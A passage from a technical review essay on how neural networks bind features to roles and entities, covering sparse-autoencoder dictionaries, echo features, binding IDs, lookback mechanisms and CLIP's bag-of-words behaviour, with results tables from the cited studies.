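| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.9785 | 0.9648 | 0.9163 | 80.84% | 99.40% | 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9710 | 0.9979 | 0.9932 | 94.11% | 99.78% | 94.92% |
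| OLMo2-13B | 0.9843 | 0.9894 | 0.9822 | 93.97% | 99.85% | 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.9897 | 0.9909 | 0.9846 | 97.94% | 99.45% | 99.92% |

The derived dictionaries reconstruct the vectors almost as well as the trained ones, as measured by R² (the share of variance explained), and their items track the concepts at least as well as the top-k latents do. Zhang and McCoy conclude that a dictionary of features can have further internal structure, and that filler-role structure goes beyond the "bag of concepts" picture while still accounting for its successes. On this view, the 159 items are real but derived from 82 fillers, three roles and one map, and the linguist's filler vector is the same in the subject item and the object item.

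The high reconstruction scores don't show that three role-specific features make up the vector. For the language models, the encoders explained at most 74% of the variance when given only the three filler-role pairs, while the dictionaries derived from them explained more than 98%. The derived dictionary calculates each item's strength from the activation itself, and nothing in the construction limits how many of the 159 items are active. Much of the improvement probably comes from these graded strengths.

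Zhang and McCoy also chose the roles themselves. In these sentences, the subject is always the first noun and always the one who acts, so "linguist as subject" could equally be "linguist as first noun". Passive sentences would separate the first noun from the one who acts.

Their causal experiment uses a passive. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the model should continue with "actor". In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation with the matching one from another prompt, here one that begins with "the linguist", and checks whether the answer moves toward "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the replacement from their encoder, by replacing "actor as subject" with "linguist as subject". In all three language models, the effects across layers and positions had a correlation above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching. The encoder's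 directions therefore affect the models' behaviour. But the student is the object throughout, and an edit that replaced "actor" with "linguist" regardless of role might work just as well. A harder test would swap the roles of the actor and the student and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

Their smaller experiments suggest a limit to reading role-specific features one at a time. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence item by item into one vector, to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced that vector with the encoder's approximation, the networks still produced the right output almost every time. Yet for one network that reversed sequences, a trained linear probe identified the first number only 59% of the time. That network's vector had role structure that the network could use but the linear probe only partly recovered.

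### The indirect-object task

In the indirect object identification task, a language model must treat two names differently because of their roles. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The repeated name is the subject, and the other is the indirect object. A list of the names in the prompt cannot determine the answer because it includes both.

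In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a supervised dictionary for this task in GPT-2 small. They described each prompt by the name of the indirect object, the name of the subject, and which of the two comes first. To get the feature for "Mary as indirect object", they averaged the activations over all prompts in which Mary has that role and subtracted the overall average. "Mary as subject" is a separate feature with its own average. Any activation is then approximately the overall average plus three features.

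Editing the indirect object takes one subtraction and one addition. Makelov, Lange and Nanda compared the model's next word after such an edit with its next word after they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt that had the desired attribute. The two words matched more than 80% of the time at every stage of the computation that they tested. The match is weaker evidence for edits to the subject's name, because the model often gave the same next word when the activation was left unchanged. The results for the indirect object are good evidence that role-specific directions can control the model's answer.

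Unsupervised dictionaries did less well. Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on prompts from the task and found many latents they could describe in terms of names and roles. But changing up to six latents per edit mainly controlled the order of the names and had only a small effect on the indirect object. Autoencoders trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes, and gave about as much control as task-trained autoencoders whose directions were random and fixed. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders exhaustively, so better ones might narrow the gap.

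Autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers have latents for another kind of content in a role, where the role is "what comes next". In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) report hundreds of latents, each for a particular token being next by induction, which means continuing a sequence from earlier in the text. For example, after a text has contained "blackboard", one latent is active at a later "black" and predicts "board". They also report latents for predicting names in GPT-2 small, and latents that causally affect the indirect-object task.

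*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a single-author study, tested more directly for latents that represent a name in a particular role. It trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 9, at the last position of 2,000 indirect-object prompts. Each of the 16 names had at least one latent whose mean activation was 30 to 52 when the name was the indirect object and 0 to 7 when it was the subject.

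Removing one of these latents lowered the model's preference for the correct name by about 0.7 on prompts where that latent's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Preference is the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two names, which averaged about 3.7 without any intervention. With fifteen latents removed at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it, because the network has redundant pathways. However, the ten most selective latents belonged to ten different names, so removing fifteen may take away only one or two that matter for any given prompt.

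These interventions don't settle whether a latent represents Mary's role or predicts the next word, because the indirect object is always the next word in this task. A latent for "Mary as indirect object" and a latent for "say Mary next" would be active on the same prompts, and removing either would make "Mary" less likely. The prompt "John gave a book to Mary. The person who gave the book was" could separate them. Mary is still the indirect object, but the next word should be "John", so only the latent for Mary's role should be active.

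### One concept, several directions

Suppose that a model does use role matrices, and that a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on its activations. Wattenberg and Viégas work through an idealised case with vectors of the form

z = x + Ay

where x and y are independent sparse sums of the same m features. If A is a random orthogonal matrix, the directions A v_1, …, A v_m are nearly orthogonal to v_1, …, v_m. Each z is therefore a sparse sum of directions from a set of 2m, and a capable autoencoder is likely to find all of them. It will have one latent for v_dog and another for A v_dog. These are echo features.

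The list of latents includes v_dog and A v_dog as unrelated items, and their directions are no more alike than those of v_dog and v_man. They are both about dogs because A maps v_dog to A v_dog, just as it maps v_man to A v_man, but the list does not contain A.

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many redundant features. Finding one would be strong evidence for echo features and would help to organise the dictionary. But in a space with more than 1,000 dimensions, some matrix will map any 1,000 linearly independent directions onto any other 1,000, even if the pairing is nonsense. A researcher would therefore need to fit the matrix on some nouns and test whether it predicts the echoes of others.

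Zhang and McCoy ran an experiment close to this on their three embedding models. During the encoder's training, they kept seven nouns out of the subject role and seven others out of the object role. The encoder was trained on "professor" only as an object, for example, and then had to predict the vectors of sentences with "professor" as the subject. It explained 95% of the variance in sentences with new noun-role pairings, compared with 97% for familiar ones. A dictionary with an independent direction for each noun in each role could not have predicted "professor as subject". This supports a shared rule, at least for simple sentences in embedding models.

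An autoencoder can also find features for one role and miss those for another. At one attention head in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that the names of the subject and the indirect object affected the answer about equally. Yet their autoencoders consistently learned latents for individual indirect objects but few for individual subjects. The supervised features for indirect objects were slightly larger in magnitude, and when the researchers shrank them, latents for subjects began to appear. Such an autoencoder might list Mary when she receives the book but not when she gives it.

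Echo features could also produce the predict/control discrepancy. In Wattenberg and Viégas's toxicity example, the vector at position i is

t′_i = t_i + A t_{i−1}

Toxic content then has the direction v when it comes from the current token and Av when it comes from the previous one. Suppose their strengths are a and b, and the toxicity of the next word depends on 0.9a + 0.1b. If a researcher trains a probe only at a final function word that is never toxic itself, a is always zero, so the probe learns Av. But reducing the activation by one unit along Av lowers the toxicity of the next word by only 0.1, while the same change along v lowers it by 0.9. The most effective steering direction is proportional to 0.9v + 0.1Av, about 84 degrees from the probe.

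Munigety's latents show a gap of this sort in a real model, though the experiment does not identify its cause. When the prompts changed to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a book to", the latents remained strongly active and still distinguished prompts with their name as the indirect object from prompts without that name. But removing a latent lowered the model's preference by only 0.42, compared with 0.89 for the original wording in the same comparison. Checking only which prompts activated the latents would not have revealed this change.

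### Two events in one vector

As Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and Bill showed, role-specific features run into trouble when there is more than one fact to represent. Take "the dog bit the man and the cat chased the mouse". If one vector represents the whole sentence, it is

r = A v_dog + A v_cat + C v_bit + C v_chased + B v_man + B v_mouse

The list now contains two agents, two verbs and two patients. The agents can go with the verbs in two ways, and so can the patients, which gives four readings:

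- The dog bit the man, and the cat chased the mouse.
- The dog bit the mouse, and the cat chased the man.
- The cat bit the man, and the dog chased the mouse.
- The cat bit the mouse, and the dog chased the man.

All four readings produce the same r. Tensor products have the same problem, because unbinding the agent role returns v_dog + v_cat, which doesn't show which animal did what. If the four readings are equally likely, the list leaves two bits of binding information unknown. With n events and different participants in each, there are (n!)² readings, or 36 for three events. The ambiguity remains because the roles bind each noun to "agent" or "patient" without binding it to an event.

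The experiments above could not have exposed this failure, because Zhang and McCoy's sentences have one clause each and the indirect-object prompts concern a single act of giving.

More specific roles, such as "biter", "bitten", "chaser" and "chased", would leave only one possible reading of this sentence. But with 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs that have two roles each, this would require 200,000 features, as many as the partial combinations in the previous section. These features also fail in the same way as those combinations when a text describes two bitings.

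Another option is to give each event its own matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a similar construction for trees, in which a parent's vector is M₁c₁ + M₂c₂ and c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of its children. Applied to the two events, it gives

r = M₁(A v_dog + C v_bit + B v_man) + M₂(A v_cat + C v_chased + B v_mouse)

The four readings now have different vectors. Ten event slots would need 21,000 features, still far fewer than 100 million, but interference becomes a problem sooner. With ten events, 30 features are active at once, and the typical error in an inner product in 768 dimensions is about 0.2. If the directions were random, counting every feature above 0.5 as present would wrongly include roughly 120 absent features.

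Event slots also create more echoes, since "dog" now has twenty directions, one for each role in each slot. The dog and the man belong together because M₁ applies to both, but the list of features doesn't include M₁ or show what their directions share. If the sentence mentions the cat first, the same two facts may swap slots and activate entirely different features. Someone reading the list would need to know the matrices and how the model assigns events to slots. A transformer might not need slots within one vector if it keeps the two events at different token positions.

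## Is binding solved by storing features at separate positions?

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so two objects don't have to share one. A defender of feature lists can argue that, given "red square and blue circle", the model stores a "red" feature at the square's position and a "blue" feature at the circle's. A list that records positions would then show which colour goes with which shape.

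The model has to do some work first, because each colour word starts out at its own position. Suppose that an attention head copies each adjective to the noun after it:

| Position | Token | Features at the start | Features after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red | red |
| 2 | square | square | square, red |
| 3 | and | and | and |
| 4 | blue | blue | blue |
| 5 | circle | circle | circle, blue |

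For "blue square and red circle", "red" and "blue" swap places in the last column. Without the position column, the two texts would have the same list.

We can write the model's whole state as a tensor product whose roles are positions:

X = Σ x_i ⊗ e_i

Here x_i is the vector at position i, and e_i has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The roles e_i are exactly orthogonal, and the model doesn't compress the table into a single vector, so features at different positions don't interfere. A single dictionary of 1,100 word features can serve every position, whereas ten event slots within one vector needed 21,000. "Red" has the same direction wherever it occurs, and a new pairing of colour and shape needs no new feature.

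Later layers can use the separation between positions. Between attention layers, a transformer processes each position on its own, so a neuron that computes "red AND square" responds only when both features are at the same position. Storing features at separate positions can provide the binding that Hänni and colleagues' construction needs in its inputs.

Greff and colleagues argue that a network needs object representations that stay separate while it relates and combines them. Token positions provide separate places to store features, but they hold words or image patches, which often don't correspond to objects.

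### Three meanings of "position"

"Position" can mean the storage slot, the row of the table that holds a vector. It can also mean the positional encoding, a signal about a token's location that the model adds to the vectors or applies inside attention, or the order in which the text introduces entities. If we put "Yesterday I drew a" in front of the example, the square moves from slot 2 to slot 6 and its positional encoding changes, but it is still the first shape mentioned.

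The defender's table uses storage slots, but the model has no direct access to the slot numbers. An attention head's output is a sum over positions, and renumbering the terms doesn't change the sum. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that only positional encoding can separate two identical patches of an image. Most language models also prevent tokens from reading later ones, which provides some information about order. A researcher can always look up which slot a feature is in, but the model can use that information only if something in its computation encodes it.

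A model can also represent an object's order separately from the slot that stores its features. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models three coloured squares and asked for the colour of the one on a given side of another. They then replaced the vector at the last token of the question with the vector from a run with different colours and a different target. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacements up to layer 19 had no effect. At layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour at the other run's target position in the original image. From layer 23, it named the other run's target colour. The last token therefore carried something like "the third square" before it carried a colour such as "black".

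Cui and colleagues also trained linear probes to read an object's place in the row from the image patches that showed it. The same probes detected this information in patches of empty background, in strips aligned with the objects. So a feature for "third in the row" can be active in a slot that doesn't contain the third object, and a reader who assumed every feature describes its own slot's contents would misinterpret that feature.

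### One vector for a whole scene

Vision models let us test how much separate storage matters. The comparison by Huang and colleagues described earlier used DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, and test images that each contained 18 coloured shapes. The best probes recovered 92% of the binding information from the patch vectors but only 49% from the summary vector. A linear probe on the summary vector recovered 14%. Probes for individual colours and shapes did equally well on both representations, removing about 91% of the errors that a constant guess would make. Pooling the scene into one vector therefore lost little information about features but a lot about binding, at least in crowded images.

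CLIP provides a harder test because it pools each image into one vector and each caption into another, then measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested it on choosing among five labels for computer-generated images of coloured shapes. With one object in the image, its accuracy was 92% on the colour-shape combinations in the generalisation set. With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, accuracy fell to 31%. Two of the four wrong labels in this test swapped the attributes ("red sphere" and "yellow cube"). A model that detected only which colours and shapes were present could usually rule out the other two and guess among the remaining three labels, which would give about 33%.

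That match is partly luck, since CLIP scored 27% and 7% on the other two sets of combinations. It had not been trained on any of the three sets. On spatial relations, such as whether a cylinder is in front of or behind a cube, CLIP scored 0% on the generalisation set. Random guessing would score higher, so CLIP must have consistently given a wrong label the highest score. In almost all of its errors, that label had the right two objects in the wrong relation.

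### Missing or unused?

CLIP could fail these tests because its vectors lack binding information or because comparing them doesn't use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested which explanation holds. They first had CLIP choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Then they trained a linear probe for each kind of object to read that object's attribute from the image vector alone or the caption vector alone. The table gives the accuracies on three synthetic datasets. Its last column gives CLIP's accuracy at choosing captions after a correction described below.

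| Dataset | CLIP's choice of caption | Probe on image vector | Probe on caption vector | Choice after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

CLIP chose the correct caption at a rate close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, but the probes recovered the attributes almost perfectly. Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with random guessing among all the attributes, which would score 0.12 or 0.25. A fairer baseline is about 0.5, because a list of what is in the scene already narrows the choice to two colours. The probes also beat this baseline. The researchers also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders scored lower, at 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. Both scores are still above 0.5, so these encoders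 probably kept some binding information despite their training.

The correction is a single matrix A, which changes the score for a match from f_image · f_text to f_image · A f_text. Koishigarina and colleagues trained A on captions with swapped attributes, without changing CLIP's weights. The large improvement shows that the image and text vectors contain compatible information about binding that the original score mostly doesn't use. The improvement was smaller on a test of attributes in natural images, where accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.69.

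A listed feature that marks the square as red could therefore be real without affecting which caption CLIP chooses.

There is also the question of how a single vector holds the pairings. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that the vector for a scene with two objects is roughly a sum of one vector for each object:

f(scene) ≈ u_(red square) + u_(blue circle)

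On one dataset, such sums explained 92% of the variance in caption vectors and 84% in image vectors. Sums of separate concept vectors (red, square, blue, circle) explained 84% and 71%. Conjunctive features need the part that concept vectors leave unexplained in order to carry binding, as the coloured-shape example showed earlier. Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors and trained new probes on what was left. The probes could barely identify individual concepts, but they still identified whole objects with an accuracy of 0.99 for captions and 0.85 for images. Probes on an untrained image encoder scored 0.66 after the same subtraction, so some of this accuracy does not depend on training the encoder.

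CLIP's pooled vectors therefore seem to contain information specific to each combination of features, and they have the same difficulty with new pairings. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's vector from a description of its objects. For objects left out of training, the predicted image vectors usually had the right concepts, but probes identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP apparently has no simple rule for combining "red" and "square" into a representation of a red square.

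Pooling can avoid this limit. When Uselis and colleagues trained similar models from scratch on synthetic scenes, the models learned to recognise objects they had never seen if training covered enough of the possible combinations. Formulas that multiply concept vectors entry by entry predicted these models' vectors well, while formulas that only add them failed to capture the pairings. A single vector can therefore bind by a general rule, but a list of the features that the rule produces again leaves out the rule itself.

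### When the facts are spread out

Many sentences put an attribute on a different token from the thing it describes. In "the square is red", "square" comes first, so in most language models no attention head can copy "red" back to the square's position. The model could copy "square" forward to "red", or combine the two at some later token, but then a reader of the list can't find the square's colour just by looking up the square's position.

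The texts about Alice and Bob raise the same problem, because each name is in a different row from its city. A table with only the words' own features is different for the two texts but doesn't pair Alice with Paris. The model needs a further mechanism to pair them, such as copying or a shared marker.

The model also has to combine information from several positions. A language model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position. If the prompt ends with "The square is", attention can fetch the one colour the model needs, much as the last token in Cui and colleagues' experiment held the target's place and then its colour. CLIP can't select information for a particular question, because its image vector has to work with any caption. When Koishigarina and colleagues added more objects to the image, the accuracy of their probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. A language model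 that has to compare two whole descriptions at one token may face the same problem, and storing features separately earlier in the text doesn't explain how the model would solve it.

### Relations between positions

An object in an image usually covers many patches. If "red" is active in ten of them, the table doesn't show whether they belong to one large red object or to several small ones. That depends on which patches go together, a relation that can't be determined from any single patch.

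Li and colleagues tested whether vision transformers represent this relation. Their simplest probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores, which can't work in general. If patches of the square score s and patches of the circle score c, two square patches total 2s, two circle patches total 2c, and one of each totals s + c, halfway between them. No threshold puts both matching pairs on one side and the mixed pair on the other. A quadratic probe, which computes x^T W y from the patches' vectors x and y, can compare the patches directly.

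On natural images, the quadratic probe identified whether two patches belonged to the same object with 90.2% accuracy in DINOv2-Large and 82.9% in CLIP. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%. Assigning each patch to an object and then comparing the assignments worked less well. Li and colleagues also report that removing the same-object signal from the activations hurt the model's performance on other tasks, which indicates that the model uses it.

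The signal is uneven, however. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026), a single-author study, measured how it changes with distance in DINOv3. For large objects, the probe's estimate of the probability that two patches of the same object belonged together fell from 74% when they were less than three patches apart to 50% when they were more than 22 apart. Singal acknowledges that much of this decline is unsurprising, because neighbouring patches tend to have similar features. The probe's particular trouble separating two objects of the same kind is more telling, because that is where a separate signal for binding would be most useful. If an image shows two cars and one is dented, the features they share don't determine which car a distant patch belongs to.

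### A feature at a position

Separate positions answer the critique for a red square and a blue circle once each colour is stored at the same position as its shape. Each item in the explanation must then include a position, so "red is active" becomes "red is active at position 2". A summary that records only whether a latent was active anywhere in the prompt loses the binding.

Slot numbers mean little from one text to the next, so even this item needs translating before it can support a general explanation. The square may be in slot 2 in one prompt and slot 6 in another. What the prompts have in common is that

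there is some position i at which both "red" and "square" are active.

This is still a statement about ordinary features, so a monitor could check it without a dictionary of coloured shapes, which supports the defender's case. But for "the dog bit the man and the cat chased the mouse", the monitor would need information linking the "dog" at one position to the "bit" at another. If the model hasn't copied the relevant features into a shared slot, the explanation has to include at least two positions and whatever connects them.

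## How do language models link an entity to its attribute across positions?

In "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.", each name is at a different position from its city. To answer where Alice lives, a language model has to use the vector for Paris rather than the one for London. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that many models do this with binding IDs, which are tags that a model adds to both members of a pair to mark that they belong together. The tags don't depend on what the members are.

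### Matching tags

For Alice and Bob, the mechanism has four steps:

1. The model assigns ID 0 to the pair that comes first and ID 1 to the other pair.
2. The vector at Alice's position comes to hold "Alice" and ID 0, and the vector at Bob's position comes to hold "Bob" and ID 1.
3. The vector for Paris comes to hold "Paris" and ID 0, and the vector for London comes to hold "London" and ID 1.
4. When a question mentions Alice, the model retrieves the city whose ID matches hers.

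If Alice lives in London and Bob lives in Paris, only the tags on the cities change:

| Position | Alice in Paris, Bob in London | Alice in London, Bob in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice, ID 0 | Alice, ID 0 |
| Bob | Bob, ID 1 | Bob, ID 1 |
| Paris | Paris, ID 0 | Paris, ID 1 |
| London | London, ID 1 | London, ID 0 |

A reader who knows what each position holds can find the pairs by matching IDs. A list that pools the positions doesn't show the pairs, because it contains the same six items for both texts: Alice, Bob, Paris, London, ID 0 and ID 1.

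Wattenberg and Viégas express the match as a condition on two token vectors:

A_id t_i ≈ A_id t_j

Here A_id is a low-rank matrix that keeps only the part of a vector that acts as an ID. The tokens at positions i and j are bound if applying A_id to their vectors gives nearly equal results. Wattenberg and Viégas compare this to a database, where a shared identifier links two records.

### Replacing and moving activations

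Feng and Steinhardt derived two predictions from this account and tested them, mainly on the language model LLaMA-30b. In their main task, the text gives countries ("Alice lives in the capital city of France") and the model has to name the capital.

They predict that each name's vector and each country's vector can be exchanged separately, a property they call factorisability. Suppose another text starts with Carol, who lives in the capital of Japan. The researchers replace the vectors for France with those for Japan and leave everything else fixed. The copied vectors contain "Japan" and ID 0, so the model should now place Alice in Tokyo. These swaps had the predicted effect and didn't change answers about the other person. When the researchers copied the name as well, the model gave the new capital for the new name, and its answers about the old name were spread roughly evenly over the candidates.

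This is evidence against a conjunctive feature at the country's position. If that position had encoded "Carol lives in Japan", copying it would not have made the model place Alice in Tokyo.

The other prediction, position independence, is that the model finds the country by its ID rather than by its position in the text. LLaMA applies its positional encoding inside attention at every layer, so a researcher can change a vector's apparent position without changing its contents. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two names past each other, then did the same with the two countries. If the positional encoding carried the binding, swapping the positions would have reversed the answers. Moving the names changed almost nothing, while moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country appeared later, regardless of whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general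 bias towards later items and correct for it when calculating accuracy.

### Tags as vectors

They then tested whether the model attaches an ID by simple addition. If it does, the vectors for our example are

z_Alice = f_E(Alice) + b_E(0)

z_Paris = f_A(Paris) + b_A(0)

z_Bob = f_E(Bob) + b_E(1)

z_London = f_A(London) + b_A(1)

The f terms represent the contents, and the b terms represent the tags. The tag on an entity and the tag on its attribute can be different vectors, as long as A_id maps both to nearly the same result.

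Researchers can't observe a tag directly, but they can estimate the difference between two tags, Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0). Feng and Steinhardt estimated it from 500 samples by subtracting the first attribute's average vector from the second's. The contents vary between texts, so they cancel out. Adding Δ_A to the vector for Paris and subtracting it from the vector for London swaps the cities' tags, and the model should then place Alice in London.

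The table gives the model's accuracy, measured against the original text. Accuracy here compares only the two candidate answers, so a value near zero means the model consistently chose the other person's city.

| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the attributes' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the entities' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
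| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The exchange also worked when the model had to use the result in further reasoning. In one test on LLaMA-65b, the text gave people's home countries and the question gave the favourite colour of the resident of each capital. Exchanging one set of tags reduced accuracy from about 0.75 to about 0.25, and exchanging both sets restored it.

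These edits meet the earlier standard for a causal test, since the model's answer depends on which tag each item had before the edit. They also work for new pairings, because any name can take any tag. The method worked across the larger LLaMA and Pythia models and was more effective as model size increased.

The binding ID account did not hold for every task. Feng and Steinhardt gave tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, a multiple-choice question with its options listed first, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They then replaced the vectors at only the last tokens of each line with vectors from a text in which the letters were swapped. Those tokens were the same in both texts, yet the model's answers switched almost completely. The vectors there must have held both the option and its letter, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. A list of the features at each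 position could show this without any IDs.

### Two readings of an ID

A defender of feature lists can say that an ID is one more feature, because it has a direction, it adds to other features, and the model uses it. The model also needs only a few IDs, rather than a separate feature for each pairing. This argument is an inference from Feng and Steinhardt's results, since they don't discuss feature lists.

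The critic can point to the last row of the table, where exchanging both sets of tags changes every ID in the text but does not change the answers. Let s be the tag on Alice and t the tag on Paris, each either 0 or 1, with Bob and London taking the remaining tags. Alice lives in Paris exactly when s = t. If all four combinations of s and t are equally likely, knowing only one of them leaves a full bit of uncertainty about who lives where, and knowing both removes it.

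IDs also don't have to form a set of separate items. In an experiment on LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between two pairs' tags and added other vectors from the same subspace. Accuracy was near 50% when the new tags were close together and high when they were far apart, even for tags outside the range the researchers had measured. Wattenberg and Viégas infer that the IDs in any text could be effectively random, as long as they are far enough apart, which is one reason a search for features could miss them.

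The models that Feng and Steinhardt studied don't seem to draw new random IDs for each text. If they did, averaging over 500 texts would cancel the IDs along with the contents, and the exchange would fail. The IDs even carry over between tasks. With three pairs in the text, the researchers erased the IDs and added back differences measured on another task. Accuracy was 0.80 with IDs from sentences about favourite foods and 0.71 with IDs from coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 for IDs from the original task and about 0.33 for guessing. The models therefore reuse roughly the same IDs, which a search for features could find. But the double exchange shows that finding an ID at one position does not reveal the pairing.

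### Tags that mark order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) suggest in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the reusable tags represent the order in which a text introduces entities. They gave Llama2-7B texts that put seven objects in seven boxes, with statements such as "The coffee is in Box Z", and then asked about one box. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to the boxes' vectors from 1,000 texts. At layer 8, one direction clearly followed the order in which the text introduced the boxes.

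Moving the vector for Box Z along this direction changed the model's answer about what was in the box. In one text, the objects after the coffee were a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat. Moving the vector by one to six steps produced these answers in order, except that three steps produced "map" again instead of "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or jump over the next. Across many texts, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the order.

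A person can check whether a box is the third one in the text, so an order-based ID has a meaning of its own. This helps the defender answer the charge that IDs can't be named. But an order-based ID fits less well with a list of separate items, because one direction represents all seven places, and its strength indicates the place rather than how much of something is present.

The meaning also concerns only order. In these texts, the third box always holds the third object, so order and binding are interchangeable, as Dai and colleagues note. Order and binding would differ in a text such as "Alice and Bob live in Paris and London, but not in that order." A model that kept using order for both names and cities would answer wrongly. To answer correctly, it would have to give new tags to either the names or the cities.

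### Pointers and addresses

A tag also has to reach the place where the model answers. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happens in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories about two characters who each fill a container with a drink. In the mechanism, called a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information, such as "first character", to two later positions. One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is the information the model may need. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the position where the model needs the payload. The attention head's QK circuit compares the pointer with the address, and where they match, the OV circuit copies the payload to the pointer's position.

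The model answers the question using two lookbacks. At the position of each drink, it stores the order IDs of the character, the container and the drink. In the first lookback, it uses the order IDs of the character and container in the question to retrieve the order ID of the right drink. In the second, it uses that ID as a pointer to retrieve the drink itself.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of stories for which the model answered the question correctly. In simplified form, the original story has Bob fill a bottle with beer before Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is about Carla's cup. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers took the vector at the last token of the second story's prompt and put it into the run on the original story.

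- Between layers 34 and 52, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer".
- After layer 56, it changed the answer to "tea".

Beer is not the correct answer to either prompt. The vector from the middle layers must have encoded something like "the first drink", which was tea in the story it came from and beer in the story it was inserted into. This is the clearest evidence for the critic's claim that such information works by reference. A feature labelled "first drink" would describe the vector correctly, but the reader would still need to look at another position to learn which drink.

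The drinks' own positions are easier for the defender to explain. Each holds the drink and the order of its character and container, so someone who knows that Bob is the first character can find his drink in the table of features by position. Exchanging this information between the drinks at layers 33 to 38 made the model choose the other drink.

The vision-language models described earlier follow a similar sequence, representing "the third square" before its colour. But Cui and colleagues found that the order information in those models comes mainly from the part that processes the image, and less from the language model's own ordering.

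### Twenty facts at once

Most evidence for order-based retrieval comes from texts with only a few facts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models up to 20 groups of related items and found three ways of retrieving an answer:

- The positional mechanism looks for a group by its place in the order.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the item named in the question.
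- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model has already worked out at an earlier position.

"Positional" refers here to the order of the groups and not to the positional encoding that Feng and Steinhardt altered.

To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers again moved the last token's vector from one prompt to another. Suppose the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. If the other prompt's vector is moved into the original run, the positional mechanism would give "jam", because Ann comes second in the other prompt and Joe comes second in the original. The lexical mechanism would give "ale", which Ann loves in the original prompt. The reflexive mechanism would give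 "pie", the answer to the other prompt's question.

In Gemma-2-2B, the positional mechanism dominated when it pointed to the first or last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring groups. The model then relied more on the other two mechanisms, and the answer's place within its group determined which one. If the answer came last, as in "What does Ann love?", the model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism, since it could copy "Ann" forward to the position of "ale". If the answer came first, as in "Who loves ale?", it relied on the reflexive mechanism, because a token cannot receive information from later ones. If the answer was in the middle of a group of three, the model used both. This pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

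They summarised it in a formula that gives each group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the indices of the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its width σ depends on i_P and is larger when i_P is in the middle of the list. The w terms are weights fitted to the model's behaviour. The table shows how closely versions of the formula predicted Gemma-2-2B's answers to questions about music, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

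| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| One exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
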